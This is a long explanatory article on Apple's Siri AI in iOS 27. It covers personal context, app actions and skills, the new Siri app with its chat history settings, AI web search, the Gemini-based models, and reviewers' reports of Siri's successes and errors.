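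For personal context, the orchestrator uses the Spotlight index, a catalogue of the content in the user's apps. Developers describe each type of content, such as a note or a message, in a standard format that Apple calls an entity schema. Siri can then find the content and show which app it came from, according to Apple's guide for developers. In *Siri AI Hands On*, the tester's iPhone took a little over a week to index everything after updating to the developer beta.

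For actions, the orchestrator uses the App Toolbox, the collection of things installed apps can do on request. For example, Mail might offer an action for drafting a message, and Calendar one for creating an event.

The index and the toolbox work entirely on the device, but the AI models that interpret requests and write answers run both on the device and on Apple's servers. Apple says its server system, Private Cloud Compute, doesn't store personal data or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple. The June announcement doesn't give the rule for deciding which requests go to a server.

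One example in Bloomberg's text uses most of these parts. Gurman wrote that users could ask Siri when they were free before scheduling something, and have it write an email that included their availability.

Suppose someone has a meeting from 1:00 to 2:00 on Thursday and a dental appointment from 3:30 to 4:30, and asks, "When am I free on Thursday afternoon?" Apple's announcement doesn't go through such a request, but its description of the parts implies roughly this sequence:

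1. The orchestrator routes the question to the user's own data, since the web can't answer it.
2. A search of the Spotlight index finds the two appointments.
3. A model, on the phone or on a server, works out the gaps. A calendar lists appointments, not free time, so the answer (from 2:00 to 3:30, and after 4:30) is a calculation rather than a search result.
4. Siri shows the answer on a card.
5. The user says, "Email those times to Anna." Siri has to carry over the times from its last answer and find Anna's address. It then uses an action from the App Toolbox to draft the email. If the user asks for an appointment at 2:30 instead, Siri uses an action that creates a calendar event.
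6. A card shows the draft or the new appointment.

Apple says Siri can also imitate how the user normally writes to each person. If the user usually sends their manager short bullet points, Siri would list the free times that way in an email to the manager.

### Who has shown the example working

Gurman described the calendar example in his text, but it isn't in 9to5Mac's list of the drawings. Apple didn't include it in the three main Siri demonstrations at WWDC, which Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* (2026) described and then reran.

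The keynote did show similar tasks. Mike Rockwell of Apple asked Siri about a concert and had it remind him to sign up for the ticket lottery. His colleague Justin Titi had Siri find a recipe his daughter had sent him, put together a menu, and text it to a group chat. On a Mac, Titi compared several building plans, asked about an electrical problem his son had mentioned, and had Siri draft an email to someone involved in the project. CyberGuy's *12 biggest Apple WWDC 2026 takeaways you need to know* (2026) noted that Siri used details from Messages and Mail for that draft.

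Reviewers tried parts of the calendar example separately. iGeeksBlog's *I tried the Calendar app in iOS 27* reported that Siri could check almost instantly whether the user was free at a given time. In Tom's Guide's *I tried the new Siri AI features*, the reviewer opened an email about an appointment and said, "Copy this to my calendar." Siri extracted the date, time and title and created the event. Moren did much the same with a flight on a webpage. After Siri found a Cult of Mac tester's conversation with a reader from more than a year earlier, the tester had it draft an email to that reader about failing components in old computers.

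| Step | Bloomberg, May 28 | Apple, June 8 | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the panel and ask | Drawn | Shown | Done |
| Find free times | Described in the text | Not in the three main demonstrations | iGeeksBlog: checking a particular time |
| Add an appointment | Described in the text | A reminder instead | Tom's Guide and Moren: from text on the screen |
| Write an email | Described, with free times included | Shown on a Mac, on another subject | Cult of Mac: on a Mac, on another subject |
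| Continue in a conversation | Described in the text | Announced | MacRumors: by swiping on a response |

Listing someone's free times is harder for Siri than checking whether they are free at 3:00. The check only requires finding whatever is in the calendar at that time, but to list every gap in a week, Siri needs every appointment, because any it misses will look like free time.

In the July beta, Siri sometimes gave incomplete lists. When Viticci asked for his overdue reminders, it left some out, and when he pointed this out, it apologized and made the same mistake again. It also listed tasks due that day twice, apparently because he had connected Reminders to Calendar. Apple may have fixed these bugs before September, but anyone emailing their free times would be wise to check them against the calendar first.

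### Personal context and onscreen awareness in use

Cult of Mac's tester had good results with personal context within a week of the first beta. He asked whether he had already preordered a book about *Doctor Who*, and Siri showed him the confirmation email from November. It also found his plans for a group breakfast in a chat, along with the casserole recipe the group had chosen.

Siri did less well with numbers and dates. It identified a dessert he had made for a party but dated it to six years earlier instead of the previous month. When he asked how many computers were in his collection spreadsheet, which listed 49, Siri answered two, neither of which he still owned.

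Viticci reported much worse results in July, writing that personal context had "literally never worked" for him. Siri found recent text messages reliably but struggled with older ones. He asked when his team had taken time off the previous summer, knowing the answer was in an email on his phone. Siri found only a general remark about a colleague resting after some time off. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's assistant for longer tasks, took a minute to give him a full list of the weeks.

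A slow index could explain some early failures, but Viticci had been using the beta for a month, and indexing took only about a week in *Siri AI Hands On*. He wondered whether the index could handle years of data from dozens of apps. Cult of Mac's tester recommended using the source links to check answers, but in one of Viticci's tests, Siri gave outdated results and the panel that should have listed the source emails was empty.

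Onscreen awareness worked better for him. With a route from Gaeta to Rome open in Apple Maps, he told Siri, in a mixture of English and Italian, that he wanted fewer mountains and more motorway. Siri suggested joining the motorway at Cassino and built a route with several stops, which he opened in Maps. RedShark News described another reviewer who had Siri read an email in a third-party app and create a calendar event from it. That reviewer thought Siri had reached the level its competitors were at about six months earlier.

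Opinions of Siri had improved by the September release. Moren asked about a pool party that his wief had texted him about, and Siri gave him the date and the guests. One guest's name was ambiguous, but Siri identified the right person because the name of that guest's partner appeared beside it. Moren still warned about misunderstandings and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), and found Siri rather slow. Three days after the release, Christoffel (2026) reported in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* that David Pogue, a technology journalist, had tried 125 requests and was impressed.

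In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, his review of the finished software, Viticci (2026) called Siri AI "a breath of fresh air" but judged its models subpar. He couldn't see Siri replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions. In his view, Siri has advantages that other companies can't match even with better models: it is built into the device, has information about the device's owner and can act in the apps people already use.

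### The limits at launch

Siri can act in an app only if the app offers it a suitable action. Developers describe these actions through App Intents, a framework that predates Siri AI. For the first version of Siri AI, the actions also had to fit templates Apple had written for particular types of app. Gadget Hacks gave mail, messages and photos as examples and warned that requests outside such categories might behave unpredictably.

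In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the developer zulfishah asked what would happen to an app whose users create tags and attach them to contacts. Those actions didn't closely match any of Apple's templates, and the developer couldn't tell from Apple's videos whether Siri would be able to use them.

The same limit applies to the calendar example. Siri could put a dental appointment in the user's calendar in September, but it couldn't book it through the dentist's app unless the booking action fitted one of the templates.

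In July, Siri had trouble combining actions even with Apple's own apps. Viticci asked it to find his latest screenshot and frame it with a shortcut he had made. It picked the wrong screenshot and said it couldn't do the two things in sequence. When he asked it to copy the screenshot instead, Siri asked him to confirm, then said it couldn't do that either.

### The expansion in iOS 27.3

On November 3, Apple released the first iOS 27.3 beta, which no longer restricts Siri to particular types of app. Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*, called this a "major reversal" for a mid-cycle update. Siri can now use any action that developers make available through App Intents, provided they update their apps.

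Apple also introduced skills, which are written instructions that developers include in their apps for complicated requests. A skill can specify which actions to use, in what order, and what to avoid. Siri first loads only the names and short descriptions of the available skills, then the full instructions for the one it needs. In Apple's example, someone asks Siri to send details of their favourite sneakers to their partner in a messaging app. Siri has to find the sneakers they marked as a favourite in a shopping app, work out who the partner is, look them up in Contacts and send the details through the right app.

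Users will often be able to leave out the app's name. For example, if a ride-sharing app is showing a Live Activity, Siri will apply "change the ride address" to that app. The example comes from Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac, in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of reactions to the announcement.

MacDailyNews' *What’s new in Apple’s third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026) also lists new actions in Apple's own apps, including unsubscribing from mailing lists, undoing sent messages, scheduling messages, organizing files and creating playlists. Siri can also analyse a whole webpage in Safari instead of only the part on the screen.

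Siri's wider access to apps has caused one privacy problem. Some apps let people lock sensitive content behind Face ID or a passcode, but in the second beta Siri could reveal it to anyone who asked the right question, according to Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026). The third beta, released on November 30, requires authentication first.

The update will also introduce daily limits on Apple Intelligence features that use Apple's servers, with higher limits for people who pay for at least 200GB of iCloud storage. Viticci found in July that Siri didn't show when it was using more processing for a request. Unless Apple has changed that, people may find it hard to predict which requests will count towards the limit.

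As of December 4, the expansion had reached only developers and public beta testers. Apple has promised iOS 27.3 for December, and Gizchina expected it between December 11 and 14, based on when equivalent updates came out in previous years.

Levytam (2026) reported in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* that developers can test their new actions and skills internally but can't submit apps that use them to the App Store until spring. The December release should therefore bring the new actions in Apple's own apps, and other companies' custom actions should follow in 2027.

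## The Siri app: past chats, file uploads and voice

iOS 27 adds a Siri app to the Home Screen of supported iPhones. The app keeps past conversations and lets users start new ones. Miller (2026) noted in *iOS 27 adds an all-new app to your iPhone's Home Screen* that Apple had never before pre-installed Siri as its own app. Siri began as an app that a startup released in the App Store in 2010, and Apple bought the company the same year. Bloomberg illustrated both the conversation screen and the page of past chats.

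### The conversation screen

The drawing of a conversation has a dark background and an "Ask Siri" field at the bottom, according to MacRumors. A microphone icon switches to voice mode, and a paperclip attaches images and other files. MacRumors' *iOS 27* (2026), a June 1 guide to the expected app, added that questions would appear in bubbles like those in iMessage and that Apple would suggest things to ask.

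Gurman wrote that the app looked and worked much like Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Apple employees were reportedly comparing it to Gemini in particular, according to iClarified's *Siri App to Sync Conversations Across Devices via iCloud* (2026). The table compares Bloomberg's version with the usual layout of the three rivals.

| Control | Siri app, as Bloomberg drew or described it | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude |
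|---|---|---|
| Typing | "Ask Siri" field at the bottom | A field at the bottom |
| Speaking | Microphone icon | A voice button near the field |
| Attaching files | Paperclip | Usually a plus button |
| Past chats | On the app's home screen, as a list or as rectangles | A list of titles in a side menu |
| Colours | Dark by default | Light or dark, as the user prefers |

The Siri app differs most from chatbot apps in where it puts past chats. Chatbot apps usually open on an empty conversation and keep old ones in a menu, whereas Gurman described a home screen full of earlier chats, as in Messages. In a list of features Gurman had reported, 9to5Mac also compared the chat bubbles and pinned conversations to Messages. Apple seems to have combined the functions of a chatbot with much of the layout of Messages.

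Bloomberg was right that the Siri app would have buttons for uploading files and starting new conversations, but both icons were different by the time of the public beta. Bloomberg had shown a paperclip for uploads, whereas beta users tapped a plus button to add an image or document, according to Engadget's guide from that period. In his May 12 report, Gurman had described the plus as the button for starting a new conversation. *Siri App* (Intriago, 2026), a step-by-step guide published in July, shows that the beta's icon for this was a sheet of paper with a pencil.

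It is unclear whether the app is always dark. MacRumors wrote that it was dark "by default", so there may also be a light version. The drawings could show either an app that is always dark or one on a phone set to Dark Mode. 9to5Mac's June articles included one picture of Siri AI with "light" in its file name and another with "dark". Siri may therefore follow the phone's setting, but the file names may refer to something other than the app.

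The app uses Siri by default, but users can switch to ChatGPT at any time, according to *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026).

### Voice mode

Apple planned a voice mode rather than dictation, according to Gurman's text, which lists "a voice mode" separately from the text field in The Star's copy. In a chatbot app, voice mode usually means a spoken conversation in which the assistant answers aloud and then listens again, while dictation only turns speech into text in the message field. Apps often use a microphone icon for either, so readers couldn't have told which one Apple planned from the icon in Bloomberg's drawing alone.

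Apple has been vaguer. Its June announcement covers Siri's new voices but doesn't mention a voice mode in the app, and on its product page Apple invites people to "type or talk naturally" without saying where. Neither Engadget nor Intriago describes a voice button in the app. Intriago recommends the app for typing to Siri where speaking would be awkward.

A voice mode would matter less in the Siri app than in a rival's app. People can already talk to Siri from any screen with the side button or the wake word, and most of those conversations appear in the app's history.

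### What attaching a file does

The AI model uses both the attached document or image and the typed words to write its answer. A tenant could attach a lease and ask how much notice they have to give, or someone could attach a photo of a chart and ask what it shows. Gurman described the purpose of attachments as "context and analysis".

Siri can sometimes find the same lease by itself through personal context, but it has to pick the right document out of everything on the phone, a step that often failed for Viticci in July. Attaching the file skips that search and should also help with long documents, since onscreen awareness starts from what's on the screen.

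People can also do this without opening the app. The text bar for follow-up questions on a result card has the same plus button, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*. On a Mac, they can control-click a file or image and ask about it, Apple says.

#### Which files, and how large

MacRumors expected the app to take images, PDFs and "other documents". Engadget mentions images and documents, and Miller mentions photos and files. Neither these sources nor Apple's product page lists the supported formats or a maximum file size. Photos and ordinary documents should work, but users will have to test large spreadsheets, audio recordings and 400-page PDFs themselves.

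Apple's planned usage limits may matter here too. Apple warns on its support page that the limits may vary with the complexity of a request, and that anyone who reaches one will have to wait before using that feature again. A question about a long report could plausibly use more of the allowance than a question about the weather, though Apple doesn't give figures for either.

#### Where Siri processes them

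Siri appears to treat attachments like any other request, handling some on the device and sending others to Private Cloud Compute. According to Apple's privacy page, dated September 14 (the day of the release), the company doesn't keep the content but may record the approximate size of the request and response, the features involved and how long the request took.

Private Cloud Compute used to run only on Apple's servers in Apple's data centres. MacRumors reports that Apple is extending it to Google Cloud, so an attached file may be processed in a Google data centre. Apple says the same protections will apply there.

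The privacy page doesn't specify which attachments stay on the phone, but users can check by turning on a log of the requests that leave the device, under Settings > Privacy & Security > Apple Intelligence & PCC Report. They can export the log as a file, and it also includes requests to outside AI services they have connected to Siri.

### The page of past chats

Bloomberg's second drawing shows earlier conversations. Gurman wrote that users could see them as a list or as "a collection of rectangles that summarise past chats". Apple shipped both layouts and calls the second one Grid. According to Intriago's guide, the list is the default, as Gurman reported, and a menu in the upper right corner switches between the two.

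Users can search, pin, rename and delete their conversations. They can also choose in the settings whether the app opens on this page or on a new conversation. Gurman had reported that option in May, according to Cult of Mac.

Intriago found that the app deletes conversations without asking for confirmation and has no folder for recently deleted ones, although Photos and Messages both have one. A careless tap on the trash icon could therefore delete a long conversation. Since the history syncs, the conversation would presumably disappear from the user's other devices too.

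Moren called the finished app "pretty barebones". His main complaint was that it stores quick questions alongside long conversations. Siri doesn't keep some short commands, such as setting a timer or playing a song, according to Engadget. But Moren's question about the average height of Norway's World Cup team got its own entry, next to a conversation about building an RSS feed for a website. He also kept finding blank entries called "New conversation" or "New photo", and wished he could filter the list to find them.

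Pinning helps with the first problem, but the user has to remember to do it. ChatGPT and Claude let people group related chats into projects, and Moren's description of the Siri app includes no such feature. The mixture is partly a result of making Siri available throughout the system. People open ChatGPT to ask a chatbot something, whereas the Siri app also collects whatever they asked in passing from the side button or the search panel.

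### Thirty days, one year or forever

Gurman reported the expiring history in his *Power On* newsletter on May 17, eleven days before the illustrations appeared. MacRumors (2026) quoted him as saying that users would be able to keep conversations for "30 days, one year, or forever", and noted that Messages has a similar setting. The released version has the same three choices, under Settings > Siri > Keep Conversations.

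Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts* found that the beta keeps chats forever by default, so users have to turn on automatic deletion themselves. Some coverage in May made the feature sound more automatic. The Next Web's *Apple's Siri app in iOS 27 will auto-delete your chats* contrasted it with the temporary chats in rival apps, which users have to turn on themselves. Google already lets people delete their Gemini activity automatically after 3, 18 or 36 months, according to EMARKETER's *Siri's privacy-first AI upgrade gives Apple a trust advantage*.

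An expiring history also differs from a temporary chat, which never enters the history. Siri's shortest setting keeps a conversation for 30 days, so someone who asks about an embarrassing medical symptom and doesn't want it kept that long has to delete it by hand.

The Tom's Guide writer thought the default was wrong. She wrote that the old Siri answered a question and was done, while the new one had saved her late-night questions and half-finished drafts in order and copied them to all her devices. She called the result "a permanent digital diary" and recommended a shorter setting. Software developer Manton Reece (2026), in *The new Siri will offer auto-deleting transcripts*, called auto-deletion a trade-off because a short history "will make for a slightly worse product".

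Both are right about some conversations. Few people will miss last year's question about a football team, but many would want to keep a plan for renovating a kitchen. The setting applies to the whole history and can't be adjusted for individual conversations. Changing it from Forever to 30 Days removes all conversations older than 30 days, so anyone doing this should first copy out whatever they want to keep.

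Gurman also wrote that Apple would put "tighter limits" on memory, the information an assistant carries over from one chat to the next. Memory is separate from the chat history that users can reread. Apple's June announcement describes the synced history and Siri's access to personal data but does not mention this kind of memory, so it neither confirms nor contradicts his claim.

### Syncing through iCloud

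On June 1, a week before the keynote, Gurman reported that the app would sync through iCloud, so users could start a conversation on an iPhone and continue it on a Mac or iPad. Apple confirmed this on June 8 and added the Apple Watch and Vision Pro to the list of devices. On the watch, a suggestion to continue a recent conversation can appear automatically in the Smart Stack, a scrolling set of widgets.

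In the EU, Siri AI is available on the Mac but not on the iPhone or iPad, so someone who starts a conversation on their Mac can't continue it on their iPhone.

Apple says the syncing is private. TechYes (2026) reported after the keynote that Siri keeps conversation logs only on the user's devices and in their end-to-end encrypted iCloud account. End-to-end encryption means that only the user's trusted devices can decrypt the data, so Apple can't read it. Apple's *iCloud data security overview*, in a version from before the release, lists "Siri information" among the data that always has this protection. But it defines this as settings, personalization and a small sample of requests, and doesn't mention conversations in the app.

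If TechYes is right, the diary of past chats that worried Tom's Guide is mostly a risk at home, where others may be able to unlock the owner's phone or use the family Mac.

### Reminders to take a break

The day after the keynote, 9to5Mac found references in the iOS 27 code to messages suggesting a break, which Siri may display after especially long conversations. In *Siri AI might display break reminders in long conversations*, Mendes (2026) connected them to the worry that some people become too attached to chatbots. In extreme cases, long exchanges have reportedly fed delusions or worsened existing mental health problems. Nicolas (2026) reported in *Siri AI soll bei langen Gesprächen an Pausen erinnern*, on the German site ifun.de, that the messages would also make clear that Siri isn't human.

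Apple wouldn't be the first to remind users to take breaks. Mendes reports that ChatGPT can show such reminders. Pritchard (2026) says in the headline of *Siri AI may actively encourage users to take a break from it* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude told him they don't suggest breaks, but Mendes's report is more reliable because chatbots are often wrong about their own features.

It is unclear whether Apple ever switched the reminders on. Its June announcement doesn't mention them, and developers often leave code for unfinished or abandoned features in released software. One MacRumors commenter thought Siri was less likely to draw people into long chats. He found that it just answered the question, without the flattery and "endless banter" he associated with ChatGPT.

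### Why have an app at all?

People can ask Siri a question, attach a file or follow up on an answer without an app. Gurman wrote on May 28 that Apple had designed the Siri app to compete more directly with ChatGPT.

For casual use, Siri may well be enough without the app. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for*, described himself as a casual user who mostly uses AI in place of search, and guessed that the average iPhone owner is much the same. After more than a month with the beta, he was satisfied with all three of the upgrades he had wanted most. Someone who wants a quick answer can swipe down from the top of the screen, so they have little reason to look for the app's icon.

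The app is useful for conversations that last longer than one sitting. Someone planning a trip over two weeks, for example, would have to explain it again each time if Siri offered only a result card and no history. The Home Screen icon may also help people who mostly use Siri to set kitchen timers notice that it can now hold a conversation. Moren thought that persuading these people to ask for more might be Apple's biggest challenge.

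In July, Viticci predicted in MacStories that Siri's new chatbot abilities would "pose a serious threat to OpenAI", although by September he couldn't see Siri replacing ChatGPT in his own work. These views are compatible because Viticci gives assistants long and complicated tasks, while many people who use ChatGPT only for simple questions now have a free alternative on their phones. They may not mind the bare app, at least until they have a few hundred conversations in it and want to find one.

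## AI web search and the models behind it

Many simple questions that people might now ask Siri instead of ChatGPT, such as a shop's opening hours or last night's score, need current information from the web. In the text The Star carried, Gurman wrote that iOS 27 would have a new AI-powered web search that "competes with tools like Perplexity". Perplexity's search engine gives a written answer with links to its sources, rather than a list of results. Gurman wrote that the search results would appear on a rich text card, and his May 12 report had mentioned bullet points and large images. He said almost nothing about how the search would work. He also wrote that Siri could use the web for other tasks, such as creating a note about how to fix a car engine.

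### From "answer engine" to "broad world knowledge"

Bloomberg had been writing about the project for most of a year. In August 2025, Gurman reported that Apple had set up a team to build an "answer engine" that would search the web to answer general-knowledge questions. A month later, he reported that the engine was called World Knowledge Answers internally and that Apple planned to release it as part of Siri in spring 2026.

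It did not launch that spring. On June 8, Apple announced that Siri AI had "broad world knowledge" and could get up-to-date information from the web "on virtually any topic". MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reported that Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told journalists after the keynote that questions about current events go to a "World Knowledge Service". The names are so similar that this is almost certainly the project Gurman had described.

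Federighi also said Apple had been building the service for several years, which is longer than Gurman's account of a new team suggests. Siri and Spotlight could already answer some factual questions before 2025, so the service may have grown out of that work.

### How such a search works

A language model learns from text that its developer collected before a certain date, so it can't know last night's score. AI search gets around this by giving the model fresh pages to read. Products differ in the details, but the usual procedure is:

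1. The software decides whether the request needs the web at all.
2. It turns the request into one or more search queries. "Should I drive to Bath on Saturday?" might become one query about the weather and another about roadworks.
3. A search index returns pages, and the software picks out the passages that seem most relevant.
4. A language model receives the question together with those passages, and writes an answer from them.
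5. The answer appears on the screen, with or without links to the pages.

The first step, deciding whether a question needs a web search, is not trivial. MacRumors' guide to Siri AI lists sample questions under "Broad World Knowledge" that differ in this respect. One asks for the opening hours of the nearest Ace Hardware, which may have changed this week. Siri could explain the difference between a pine warbler and a goldfinch without searching, because it hasn't changed since Apple trained its models. Calculating a 15% tip on $84 ($12.60) takes only arithmetic.

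Apple has described parts of the procedure for Siri AI, and the rest is inference.

| Step | What Siri AI does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | The system orchestrator routes each request; questions about current events go to the World Knowledge Service | Apple |
| Write queries | Siri presumably rewrites the request and adds details such as the date | Inferred |
| Retrieve pages | The service finds current information from the web, without Google Search as its foundation | Apple, though not how it chooses pages |
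| Write the answer | A language model generates it, probably on a server | Apple for the model, inferred for the server |
| Show links | Some answers come with links to sources | Beta testers |

Apple has run its own web crawler, Applebot, for more than a decade, and the World Knowledge Service may well use the pages it collects. The service seems to be separate from the models that write the answers. Viticci, in his review of the finished software, lists "World Knowledge" and "Cloud Pro", Apple's most capable server model, as separate additions to the action that lets people use Apple's models in their own shortcuts.

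### Apple's example: the next solar eclipse

Apple's first example of a web question was when and where to see the next solar eclipse. On June 8, the correct answer was August 12, when a total eclipse would be visible from parts of Greenland, Iceland and Spain. That eclipse was over by the time the public got iOS 27 in September. The next one, on February 6, 2027, is an annular eclipse, in which the moon leaves a ring of sunlight uncovered. Its path runs from Chile and Argentina across the Atlantic to West Africa.

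Suppose someone in Chicago asks the question in December 2026. The process probably goes something like this:

1. The orchestrator works out that the question isn't about the user's own data and sends it to the World Knowledge Service.
2. Siri writes a query. "Next" means nothing without today's date, so Siri has to put the date in the query or give it to the model separately. "Where" may also require the user's location.
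3. The service returns pages about eclipses. Some of them date from before August and still call the August eclipse the next one.
4. The model has to ignore those pages and write that the next eclipse is on February 6, along with where it will be visible. A good answer would add that people in Chicago won't be able to see it.
5. Siri shows the answer on a card. The user can then swipe to ask a follow-up question, such as when an eclipse will next be visible from home.

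Apple has described the routing, the generated answer and the follow-up questions. The handling of dates and old pages is inferred from how AI search generally works, but any system that answers this question correctly must handle both somehow.

The eclipse is an easy example in that reliable pages agree on the date, because astronomers calculate eclipses centuries in advance. Apple's second example, asking when a musician is coming to town, is harder because tours change and a fan site may still list a cancelled show.

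### Links to sources

Links let the user check which page an answer came from. In *Siri Finally Grows Up*, iDrop News' hands-on test of the first beta, Siri's answer included clickable source links. The Siri app also has "Sources" pop-ups, though one that Viticci found in his July test for MacStories was empty.

The September release probably kept this arrangement, and the empty pop-ups are more likely a bug than a design decision. A model can misread a page and still cite it, so a link doesn't guarantee a correct answer. For the eclipse, though, a user could settle the question by tapping a link to an astronomy site.

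### Google's part

Accounts of the Gemini agreement give different dates for it, partly because the press reported on the negotiations months before the companies announced anything. Apple and Google's joint statement is dated January 12, 2026 (Google, 2026). It describes a multi-year collaboration in which the next generation of Apple's models "will be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Gemini is the name of both Google's family of AI models and its chatbot. According to the statement, Apple concluded after careful evaluation that Google's technology was the most capable foundation for Apple's models.

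The statement gives no price, and *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article on the deal, noted that the companies hadn't disclosed the financial terms. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple was planning to pay about $1 billion a year, which is the figure usually cited. The deal wasn't final then, so the actual price may be different.

In June, Apple put more emphasis on its own work. Its announcement of the new Apple Intelligence described the models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". Federighi went further in his talk with journalists, saying "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none," according to MacRumors. He said Apple doesn't use the models Google offers its customers or the Gemini app's code, and doesn't base Siri's knowledge on Google Search.

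Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said Apple trained its models on its own data and then refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", a technique called distillation. The developer collects a large model's answers to many questions and trains another model to produce similar ones. The second model gains some of the first one's abilities, but it is a separate model, and questions put to it don't go to the first. The descriptions "based on Gemini" and "none of the Google Assistant" can therefore both be true.

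Apple lists five models on its machine-learning research site. A model's parameters are the numbers set during training, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size.

| Model | Size | Where it runs | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion parameters | On the device | General tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time | On the newest devices | Expressive voices, dictation |
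| AFM 3 Cloud | Not given | Apple's chips, in Private Cloud Compute | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Not given | Apple's chips, in Private Cloud Compute | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Not given | Nvidia chips in Google Cloud, under Private Cloud Compute | Complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools |

As MacRumors reported it, Subramanya's remark about Gemini's outputs covered the four models that run on Apple's chips. He said the quality of the fifth, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, was "similar to Gemini frontier models". Federighi's denial doesn't strictly rule out a version of Gemini that Google made only for Apple. Apple's research page makes this less likely because it says all the models "shared a common initial foundation" before Apple specialized them. The page doesn't say who built that foundation.

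On the day of the announcement, Viticci guessed in MacStories that AFM 3 Cloud derived from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Cloud Pro from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both Gemini models belong to Google's faster, cheaper line. He made it clear that he was inferring this.

In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Julien Simon (2026) looked for traces of Google in the larger on-device model by observing it from the outside on a Mac. The only one he could measure was the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. Its vocabulary has 262,144 entries and is the same as that of Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download. This fits with Apple's account of a collaboration, though a shared vocabulary can't show how much of the rest came from Google.

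### What the published numbers measure

Bloomberg's illustrations can show that a Siri answer has bullet points and a picture, but not whether the answer is correct. Whoever drew the answer card also chose the words on it, so a wrong eclipse date would look as convincing as the right one. Judging accuracy requires asking the finished product questions and checking its replies.

In June, Apple published tests in which its human graders compared the new models' answers with those of their 2025 predecessors, judging whether they followed instructions, were truthful and were well presented. The graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of text prompts and the old server model on 8.7%, with no preference on about 27%. For the smaller on-device model, the margin was narrower, at 45.6% to 23.3%. Apple also reported that overall satisfaction with AFM 3 Cloud's answers was roughly 36% higher than with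 the old model's, and that Cloud Pro added about another 10%.

These are large improvements over a weak starting point. Apple compared its models only with each other, so the figures don't show how Siri compares with ChatGPT or Gemini. They also measure the models rather than the whole search. An excellent summary of an outdated page could still give the user the wrong date.

Few independent test results are available. In October, Simon gave 20 math problems to Apple's larger on-device model and three other models that run on the same Mac. Apple's model came last, but it used about a third as much energy as the best of the open models he ran. Apple advises developers not to use the on-device model for basic math, code or logical reasoning.

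This is weak evidence about Siri's web answers, which probably come from a server. Simon quotes a 2025 Apple report that describes Apple's earlier on-device model as "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge", and the new one is still small compared with chatbot models.

### How Siri compares with other assistants

Viticci wrote in July that Apple's models felt two years old next to Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. He also thought they were worse than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free ChatGPT users had, which is the more relevant comparison for most iPhone owners. But he thought Siri's answers were close enough to that model's that people might choose Siri for convenience. In September he still described Apple's models as "vastly behind" the leading ones on benchmarks.

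Other testers saw less of a gap. The iDrop News tester found Siri's information accurate but less detailed than Gemini's. The tester preferred Siri for quick answers and recommended Gemini or ChatGPT for exploring a topic in depth. One commenter under MacRumors' guide had given Siri and Gemini the same prompts and found them equally good. Another commenter, however, had gone back to searching from Safari's address bar because, as far as they could tell, the new Siri didn't search online at all.

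The disagreement is partly about what people ask, since Viticci gives assistants much harder work than looking up a shop's opening hours.

### Errors in practice

In June, Cult of Mac's tester asked Siri, "Where is Alice Merton playing live?", a question similar to Apple's concert example. Siri replied that the singer had no upcoming dates in the United States and had last performed on a European tour in March, but her website listed a festival in Germany on June 23. Siri may have been right about the United States, but it had apparently narrowed the question to that country, perhaps because of the tester's location. ChatGPT also answered the question incorrectly.

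Siri did better with a Phoebe Bridgers concert in Detroit. It found the right show, explained how to get tickets and distinguished the general presale from the artist's own. But when Viticci typed a request for Bridgers's latest single, Siri offered an EP from two years earlier, though it answered correctly when he asked aloud. The information was evidently available to Siri, so the mistake probably arose in the search or in how Siri used the results.

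He also ran into obvious failures. Siri often replied that something had gone wrong without explaining what, and a question that failed by voice could work seconds later when he typed it. He noticed this more often when Siri took longer to respond, which made him suspect that the larger server model was the cause.

A language model can also invent an answer when it finds nothing. Techlicious' *Is the New Siri Really Better* reports that its reviewer had not caught Siri doing this, and that Siri said so when it couldn't find something. That is encouraging, but one person's experience can't rule out an error that occurs in, say, one answer in fifty, and invented answers are easy to miss unless the user checks them.

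Reports from the autumn, after the public release, are mixed in a different way. In October, *Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026) described how the podcaster asked Siri about any past donations to an app called Blip. Within a second or two, Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to donate. The post also pictures the Siri app explaining what Anthropic had said about the dangers of advanced AI in the financial documents for its stock market listing, a recent topic of the kind that calls for a web search. On long walks, however, the podcaster found the new Siri had become "very hit or miss".

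The complaints continued into November. Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, considered Siri AI better than the old Siri but still "clearly in a testing phase", with inconsistent bugs. A day later, Stinson (2026), in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now*, reported that it struggled with lists and smart home commands, and explained how to go back to Siri Classic.

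Lists and smart home commands don't depend on web search, and the old Siri had handled them for years. People notice immediately when a lamp stays off, but they are much less likely to notice that Siri has left out a concert in Germany. The number of complaints therefore doesn't reliably show how often its web answers are wrong.

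## The menu for choosing another AI service

Bloomberg's drawing of the Search or Ask panel included a drop-down menu for putting a question to another assistant. Writing for The Verge, Bonifield read its options as Ask, Siri and ChatGPT. In the text that The Star carried, Gurman mentioned a button that opens a menu of "external agent choices", but didn't list them.

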